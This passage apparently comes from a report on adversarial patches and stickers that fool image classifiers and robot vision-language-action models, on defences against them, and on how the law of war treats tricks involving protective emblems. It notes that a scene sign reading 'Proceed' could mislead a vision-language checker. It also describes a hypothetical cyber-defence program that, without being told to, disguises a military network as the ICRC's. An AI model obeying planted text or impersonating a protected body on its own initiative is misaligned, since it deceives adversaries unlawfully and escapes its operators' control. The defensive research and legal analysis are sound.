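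The method may fail on small emblems, because a mask large enough to remove a sticker may also remove the emblem, and the classifier then can't identify it. The method also assumes one small patch, which isn't the case if an attacker recolours the whole emblem or puts stickers in several places.

### Defences for robots

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, adapted the two rounds of masks to try to protect vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot. These movements are lists of numbers, so two predictions will hardly ever match exactly. The program therefore accepts predictions that differ by no more than a tolerance, which the researchers set using runs without an attack.

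The test used a real robot arm that had to pick up and put down an object, with ten trials in each condition.

| Condition | Successful trials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No patch | 9 |
| Patch, no defence | 4 |
| Patch, with defence | 6 |
| Patch, with defence and a certificate for the whole run | 3 |

The last row counts only successful trials in which every decision passed the masking test. With the defence, there were two more successes, which could easily be luck with so few trials. In simulation, which had many more trials, the four models with the defence averaged success rates of 83.5% to 94% under patch attacks, and certified rates of 61.75% to 94%.

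The certificate means that the robot moved roughly as it would have without the patch, but it does not guarantee that the robot completed the task. Lu and colleagues chose a tolerance that allows up to half of ordinary, unattacked runs to miss the certificate. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but guarantee less about each. The method also requires a lot of computation. With 64 masks, as in some of their tests, a single decision could require more than 4,000 predictions in the worst case, although the program usually stops sooner.

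Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, found a signal inside the model that rose when a patch was in view. They trained a simple detector to notice the attack and weakened the signal whenever the detector fired. In simulation, one model completed 54.4% of its tasks without an attack, 26.0% when a patch appeared ten times during the task, and 32.4% under that attack with the defence. For a smaller model, the defence raised the success rate under the same attack from 6.2% to 7.6%, but lowered the rate without an attack from 41.4% to 36.6%. They haven't yet tested the defence on unfamiliar attacks or on a physical robot. An attacker who knew about the signal could presumably look for a patch that doesn't trigger it.

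### Asking another sensor

A printed pattern designed for a camera should not affect radar. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining sensors, and the TNO experiment gives this some support. Van Lier and colleagues' overlay reduced the detector's score by an average of 75% to 97% under the conditions it was designed for, but by only 2% to 42% with another type of camera or at another time of day. However, they trained a separate detector for each condition, so the change of sensor may not explain the whole difference.

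An attacker can also design a marking for two sensors at once. The LoSA logos were designed for both visible light and infrared, though only in digital images.

Zhang and colleagues warn against relying only on a vote among sensors. They describe a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software reclassified her at least six times and each time discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. No one had attacked the car, but an unusual situation had confused several sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep track of an object even when its label changes.

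A second sensor has a more basic limitation with emblems, because radar can confirm that there is a vehicle under the paint but doesn't register the paint's colour. If the camera detects a red cross and the radar detects a lorry, both may be right, and the radar adds no information about the emblem. Comparing sensors therefore protects object detection much better than it protects the reading of markings.

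### Checking the reading against the scene

A context check is closer to what people do when they notice that a reading makes no sense. Ma and colleagues give the example of a phantom 5 km/h limit on a motorway, which might make a self-driving car brake suddenly in fast traffic. A system with a map could detect that such a limit is very unlikely there and look for more evidence before braking, such as whether other cars were slowing down or there were roadworks ahead.

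As with the stickered stop sign and the red disc, such checks miss wrong answers that suit the scene and can reject genuine signs. An old map would not predict a temporary speed limit after an accident, for example, but a driver would want the car to obey it. The designer has to decide how much evidence should override a strong expectation, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose a place where the false reading looks normal.

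Using a vision-language model as the checker would add knowledge of what belongs where, but also the model's own weaknesses. A sign like the one that read "Proceed" could mislead it too, unless the checker ignores instructions in the scene or relies on information the attacker can't alter, such as a map.

### Evidence from real adversaries

Researchers carried out all of the attacks described here, and none of their papers cites a confirmed case of an adversary using a calculated marking against a system in service. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a hiding attack is meant to go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the defender at a disadvantage. An army that discovered such an attack would also have good reasons to keep quiet while it retrained its models.

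Retraining may be quick once someone has found the marking. Zhang and colleagues expect software updates to take hours, but say the time needed to detect an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck. They compare the situation with the contest over radar and radio in the Second World War, when the side that recognised and countered a new trick faster gained the advantage. A marking that works for a few days could be enough for one operation.

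A decisive field trial would test a complete current system, including its tracking, memory and other sensors, operated by someone other than the attackers. The attackers would commit to their markings beforehand, using only information that a real adversary could obtain. The trial would present the marked emblems in random order, at working distances and in different weather, along with plain versions of the same emblems, versions with meaningless stickers of the same size, and emblems under a tarpaulin. People who know the emblems would separately judge what each one meant. If the calculated stickers fooled the system much more often than the meaningless ones, while people still read the emblems correctly, the danger would be practical. If they did no better than random stickers or mud, the sceptics would be right about that system. The trial would have to count phantom emblems separately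 from missed ones, because results from production cars suggest that a system can resist attacks that cause one of these errors but not attacks that cause the other.

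## Protective emblems and military insignia in war

A marking that works only some of the time can still be useful in war, because an army that loses confidence in its software may stop using it. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague who specialises in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, classifies attacks on military AI by what an opponent might gain. He then asks who is legally responsible for the damage.

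### What an opponent could gain

Kwik distinguishes five aims:

- The system strikes its owner's forces, for example because it identifies the owner's tanks as the enemy's.
- The system strikes civilians. If an automated gun turret fired on villagers, the outcry could force an army to retire every turret of that type.
- The system strikes anything except the opponent's forces. Kwik compares this with the false reports that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which drew bombs away from military targets but onto civilian neighbourhoods.
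- The system overlooks the opponent's soldiers, who can then advance, retreat or destroy it.
- The system makes more errors of every kind until its owner withdraws it. Smoke has a similar effect on laser-guided bombs, since whoever lays the smoke can't choose where the bomb will land.

More precise aims are harder to achieve, just as targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. Kwik thinks the most precise aims may require a backdoor, where the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears. Someone who relies on a marking alone usually cannot see the system's output, so they may not know whether it classifies hidden soldiers as civilians, classifies them as trees or fails to detect them, and this uncertainty matters legally.

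### An unread patch and an unread red cross

Suppose an army wears a shoulder patch that its own soldiers recognise but enemy software misreads. A detector may still find a person with a rifle, but the patch removes one clue the software could use to tell which side that person is on. The software might classify the wearer as unidentified, as a civilian or as a soldier on its own side. Any of these errors could save the wearer's life, but the law treats them differently.

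The patch could also endanger the people who wear it. Models trained on similar pictures tend to make similar errors, so the army's own drones might misread it too. Soldiers who recognise each other cannot correct a drone that fires without their approval.

People in a hospital with a red cross on its roof want everyone to recognise the emblem, including the enemy's software. Missing the emblem leads to a strike only if the system also has some reason to treat the building as a target. Relief work can provide several such reasons. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 Just Security article, points out that humanitarian workers, like armies, often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, work from secure compounds and rely heavily on communications equipment.

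A toy program shows why the emblem matters so much in such a place. The program adds 2 points for a convoy, 1.5 for armoured vehicles and 1 for heavy radio traffic, subtracts 3 for a protective emblem, and recommends a strike on anything above 4. A relief compound with all three military-looking features scores 1.5 if the program detects the emblem and 4.5 if it doesn't. Mud or faded paint could be enough to hide the emblem from the program. An opponent who deliberately interfered with the emblem would be pursuing the second of Kwik's aims and using someone else's weapon to kill civilians.

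### Ruses, perfidy and misuse of emblems

The relevant treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It separates lawful tricks from unlawful ones:

| Act | Article | What it involves | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruse | 37(2) | Misleading the enemy without breaking another rule, as with camouflage or decoys | Yes |
| Perfidy | 37(1) | Killing, injuring or capturing enemies by betraying their trust in a false claim to legal protection | No |
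| Misuse of an emblem | 38 | Using a protective emblem improperly, even if this harms nobody | No |

If enemy software labels the wearer of the patch an unidentified person, the patch works like camouflage and is a ruse. The protocol also requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack, but a patch that people can read presumably satisfies that duty even if software can't.

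If the software classifies the wearer as a civilian, they gain a protection that belongs to other people. Hiding this way doesn't by itself meet the definition in Article 37, which requires that someone is killed, injured or captured. Kwik borrows the term "simple perfidy" for abuses of legal protection that bring only a military advantage. He still considers them undesirable because they undermine the protection the law gives everyone else.

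Article 39, which covers enemy insignia, is relevant to the third possible error, in which the software reports one of its own side's soldiers. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, describe two interpretations of the rule in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). The narrow one bars armies from using enemy insignia to support an attack, and the broad one also bars using them to shield or favour military operations. Neither was written for a patch that looks like enemy insignia only to a machine.

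Kwik and Wiese focus mainly on protective emblems. They imagine a program that defends a military computer network and learns by trial and error. It might discover that attackers tend to leave the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) alone, and then disguise the network as the ICRC's without being told to. Their initial view is that this would still break Article 38. The ban is absolute, so it does not matter whether a person intended the misuse, whether the trick worked, or whether it fooled a human or another program.

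This reasoning clearly covers a visible red cross on an ammunition truck, but less clearly covers a pattern that only software classifies as a red cross. The emblem has its meaning by human agreement, and nobody has agreed that such a pattern stands for anything, so a lawyer could argue that wearing it is not a use of the emblem. Another lawyer could answer that Article 38 exists to preserve trust. An army that discovered the trick might set its software to ignore red crosses, which would harm medics just as a painted fake would.

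Kwik's 2024 article raises the question of misuse but leaves it open. It also describes soldiers who only want to avoid the label "soldier" but unknowingly make the system report "ICRC personnel". If the pattern counts as an emblem and Article 38 is as absolute as Kwik and Wiese later argue, the soldiers' ignorance would be no defence.

### Whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy

Article 37 describes perfidy as inviting an adversary's confidence in order to betray it. A sentry who lets an apparent medic approach has placed confidence in that person, but lawyers disagree about whether a drone can place confidence in anyone.

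One argument for treating the trick as perfidy is that the drone carries out its owner's will. The owner decided in advance that it should spare medics, and anyone who makes it falsely detect a medic exploits that decision. Kwik prefers to read "adversary" as meaning a human being, because a machine executes its programming and has no confidence to betray. He accepts that the case for perfidy is stronger when an operator cancels a strike because the screen shows a protected person, since the marking has then deceived a human.

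Suppose soldiers wear a pattern that makes drones report them as medics, then get close to an enemy position and open fire. On his reading, they would have a much weaker defence if an operator was watching the drone's feed than if the drone was working alone, although they could hardly know which it was. The rule would also cover fewer deceptions as armies handed more decisions to machines. Treating the drone as its owner's agent avoids both problems but stretches the ordinary meaning of "confidence". Kwik describes his own remarks as preliminary, and no treaty deals specifically with attacks of this kind.

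Kwik is similarly tentative about human shields. An opponent might make a system falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that it calls off the strike as disproportionate. His first instinct is that this isn't shielding, because the ban on human shields exists to keep real civilians out of danger and there are none on the roof.

### Who counts as the attacker

When a misled weapon fires, the law places most of the duty to protect civilians on whoever counts as the attacker. Under Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection, as a hospital does.

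The attacker is normally the side that uses the weapon. If deception makes a bomb miss, the side that dropped it is still the attacker. But an opponent who hacks a weapon and fires it is clearly making an attack. A marking that changes what the weapon reports falls somewhere between these cases.

The Oslo Manual of 2020, in which a group of experts set out their view of the law on new military technology, is not binding but addresses this middle ground. As Kwik summarises it, the manual separates three situations:

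1. The opponent knowingly or intentionally directs the weapon's violence at a target, or a category of targets, of their choice.
2. The opponent intends the weapon to strike civilians or protected objects, or to strike indiscriminately.
3. The opponent makes the weapon strike indiscriminately and could foresee this, but didn't intend it.

In the first two situations, responsibility passes to the opponent. In the third, the weapon's owner seems to keep the duties of an attacker, although the opponent may have broken a more general duty to take care. William Boothby, a legal scholar whose work Kwik draws on, describes a related idea, the parry. Someone who knocks a blow aside redirects the violence without choosing a new victim and, in his view, does not become the attacker.

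Kwik objects to the manual's third situation. Many misleading patterns are invisible to people, so even a careful owner may not notice one until the weapon has fired. If the owner cannot act and the opponent has no duty to, nobody protects the civilians. He therefore proposes that the opponent also count as the attacker if they could reasonably have foreseen the harm, even if they didn't want it.

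| What the opponent is trying to achieve | Does the opponent count as the attacker? |
|---|---|
| The system strikes its owner's forces | Yes |
| The system strikes civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| The system strikes anything except the opponent's forces | If harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| The system overlooks soldiers | Usually not |
| The system becomes less accurate | If harm was reasonably foreseeable |

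Whether deceiving an enemy's system counts as an attack depends heavily on circumstances. A pattern that makes a weapon waste its shots is less likely to kill civilians in an open field than in a town. If someone tampers with the training data of a system that the enemy may use next month, the harm is probably too remote to foresee. A backdoor is most likely to count as an attack, because its author controls when the error happens.

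Opponents who don't count as attackers still have duties. For example, they may not cause an error that will obviously make a weapon fire indiscriminately in a crowded street. But only attackers have to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage.

Kwik's test may reward ignorance. In most realistic cases, the opponent does not know which model they face and can foresee less than a researcher with full access. The word "reasonably" helps, since a court could ask what a sensible person would have expected, but a sensible person might also have little idea what an unfamiliar model will do. Kwik concedes that it will often be hard to prove what someone knew. The marking may be gone within minutes, and only the weapon's owner has the records that would show what went wrong. He replies that the test is mainly for people who want to obey the law and need to know their duties beforehand.

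Under this test, anyone who tampered with the hospital's emblem to cause a strike would fairly clearly be attacking civilians. The army whose software missed the emblem would still have to monitor its systems and make them resilient, but Kwik limits this duty to attacks that the army could foresee and identify. After years of published research, an army can't easily claim that misleading markings in general were unforeseeable, though it might honestly have missed a particular one. If weather alone had worn the emblem away, no opponent would share the responsibility.

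### Testing whether software reads emblems

An article in Just Security calls for the United States to change how it tests its targeting software. The Defense Department does not specifically require such software to recognise aid workers, and protective emblems appear to be absent from the training data or treated as background. The article proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm that a system had been checked against local conditions, including the aid organisations in the area.

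The article treats this as a legal duty under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and the matching customary rule. Its argument depends on the customary rule because the United States has not ratified the Protocol.

Four strikes on civilians are the background to this section. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after the aid worker had loaded water jugs into his car. In November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters near the Lebanese border, also after people had loaded water jugs into a car. In April 2024, Israeli forces struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen aid convoy. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran.

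Nobody has established that AI caused any of these deaths. The article calls it "a very real possibility" that software matched the water jugs to patterns it had learned from car bombs, but says it is impossible to know how those two targets were selected. It also says the extent of AI's contribution to the Minab strike is not yet clear. The Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias in the Kabul case, which the article calls a common problem with AI. Confirmation bias is also common in people, so it is weak evidence that an algorithm was involved.

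Even if software contributed, the proposed test might not have helped. The article mentions no emblem on either car or on the school, and World Central Kitchen's logo is not one of the emblems that the Geneva Conventions protect. The strikes are better evidence for testing how software handles civilians in general. The argument for testing emblems has to rest on the simpler point that before an army relies on its software, it should know whether the software can recognize a red cross.

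If a system recognizes a protective emblem in all of 299 independent test pictures taken under the same conditions, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% under those conditions. Three emblems at four distances, by day and night, in new and worn paint, make 48 sets of conditions, so testing each to the same standard would take 14,352 pictures. A large army could do this. But passing the test would not show how the system performs under other conditions, or how it handles a marking designed to mislead it.

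The obvious objection is that enemies will paint red crosses on their depots. Just Security answers that an enemy's crime does not release an army from its duty to protect civilians. This is right, but it doesn't remove the incentive to fake emblems. More practically, the test applies only to what the software recommends, so officers who suspect a fake can still investigate and order a strike themselves. The rule would need careful wording, however, because a tank driving past a hospital remains a lawful target even when it appears in the same picture as an emblem.

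### Weapons that refuse to strike

In *AI in Weapons*, the Australian defence researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose building the check into the weapon itself. They ask why a missile with an advanced seeker could not identify a red cross and abort the strike. People would still choose the target, but on the way there the weapon would look for protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender. If it found one that the planners had not expected, it would override the order to attack.

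They call this "minimally-just" autonomy and contrast it with more ambitious designs, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which has to reason about proportionality and the rules of engagement. Their weapon can call off an attack that people have ordered but cannot start one. An error in the check therefore can't directly create a new victim, though soldiers who needed the strike could die as a result.

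Such errors could easily outnumber the correct decisions. Suppose that an army orders 1,000 strikes, that five of the targets unexpectedly carry a real emblem, and that the weapon recognises 90% of real emblems but also wrongly detects one on 2% of the other targets. It would stop about 24 strikes, only four or five of them correctly. Sparing those hospitals may well be worth 20 wasted missiles, but commanders who mostly see false alarms will be tempted to switch the check off.

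False emblems are a greater danger here than with a test of recommendations, because the weapon acts on its own reading. Scholz and Galliott reply that a false red cross is conspicuous and that an army can compare suspicious sites with the Red Cross's own information. Once planners know that an emblem is false, it is no longer unexpected and the weapon will ignore it. Planners could therefore defeat the safeguard by declaring every emblem expected, so Scholz and Galliott want the decision logged for later review.

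They also consider markings that people and machines read differently, including a red cross that only the weapon can detect. They cite an experiment in which ordinary detectors identified stop signs with stickers on them correctly every time to show that the threat is limited. Later trials on production cars are less reassuring, because phantom signs worked much better than attempts to hide real ones. An enemy would need a phantom emblem to protect a depot from this weapon.

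Scholz and Galliott would publish the code and training pictures so that poorer countries could afford the technology and researchers could find its flaws. Publication would also give every enemy white-box access. Scholz and Galliott expect open testing to strengthen the system over time, which is plausible, but the first armies to use it would bear the risk.

### An emblem that transmits

A painted emblem is no help if the weapon's camera can't resolve it. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, therefore propose that hospitals should also announce themselves by radio. The German defence ministry funded the project, which led to a journal article, *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024). For a fixed site, the 2023 version works roughly like this:

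1. The hospital transmits a radar signal.
2. The approaching weapon finds its own position by GPS and uses the signal to work out where the transmitter is.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site is registered there.
4. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and waits for the tag to answer.
5. If everything matches, it breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

There may be little time for the last exchange. Hinck and colleagues estimate that tags with their own power source have a range of anywhere from a few metres to several kilometres, depending on the surroundings, and a missile flying at 250 metres a second covers two kilometres in eight seconds. If a signal is missing or the database can't be reached, Hinck and colleagues would let a person decide.

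A radio emblem would work in the dark and would not depend on an image classifier, so no sticker could hide it. But an enemy could jam it, and a fake would be more useful to an enemy than a painted one because it would stop weapons automatically. It would also be harder to expose, since nobody can photograph a radio signal. Hinck and colleagues raise these objections themselves and suggest digital certificates, like those that prove a website's identity. A neutral body such as the ICRC would issue them and could revoke them after misuse. A standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, but a simple radio tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate.

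Medical teams on the move can't carry a radar transmitter, so Hinck and colleagues suggest instead tagging every weapon in the world and having autonomous systems spare anyone without a tag. This seems unworkable, because soldiers could make themselves immune by removing the tag, and leaving it on would help the enemy find them.

Cost is an obstacle even for hospitals. Every state would have to fit its weapons with the right sensors and software, and retire any weapons it could not convert. A state that cheated could blame a software fault. Just Security welcomes the search for a new emblem but argues that the technical hurdles are too high for quick adoption. It favors testing existing emblems instead.

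A transmitter would not stop an attacker who means to hit a hospital. Hinck and colleagues mention attacks on hospitals in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and al-Atareb, Syria, in 2021, even though the warring parties had received the hospitals' coordinates.

### The ICRC's digital emblem

The ICRC is developing an authenticated emblem for computers. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, it would mark digital assets, such as the servers of hospitals and aid organisations, to show people who carry out cyber operations that the law protects those assets. Work began in 2020, and after nearly four years of consultation the ICRC settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM).

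The ICRC showed a prototype of its digital emblem near Geneva on 9 July 2026. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that it was developed with ETH Zurich and that several national Red Cross societies have tried it. The emblem is a cryptographic signature that identifies the protected system. Real-world testing and standardisation come next, according to GZH's *Cruz Vermelha cria 'emblema digital' para ampliar proteção humanitária ao ciberespaço* (2026). The ICRC is still discussing with governments how to bring the emblem into international law, so it does not yet have the legal standing of a painted red cross.

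JusticeInfo's *Red Cross eyes digital emblem for cyberspace protection* reports critics' worries that the emblem would give criminals and hostile states a convenient list of soft targets, and that attackers would claim it falsely. The signature is a good safeguard against false claims and would make it very hard for a program like the one Kwik and Wiese imagine to pass as the ICRC, but it doesn't stop attackers from using the emblem to find soft targets. Philippe Stoll, who works on the project, accepts in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that an emblem cannot prevent an attack, but says that attackers will no longer be able to claim they didn't know.

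ADEM would not help a drone recognize the red cross on a hospital roof, because the drone's camera never contacts the hospital's servers. In principle, an army's targeting software could look up certified sites before a strike. Somebody would then have to link each certificate to a building and update the links as field hospitals moved, and the warring parties would have to trust whoever did this.
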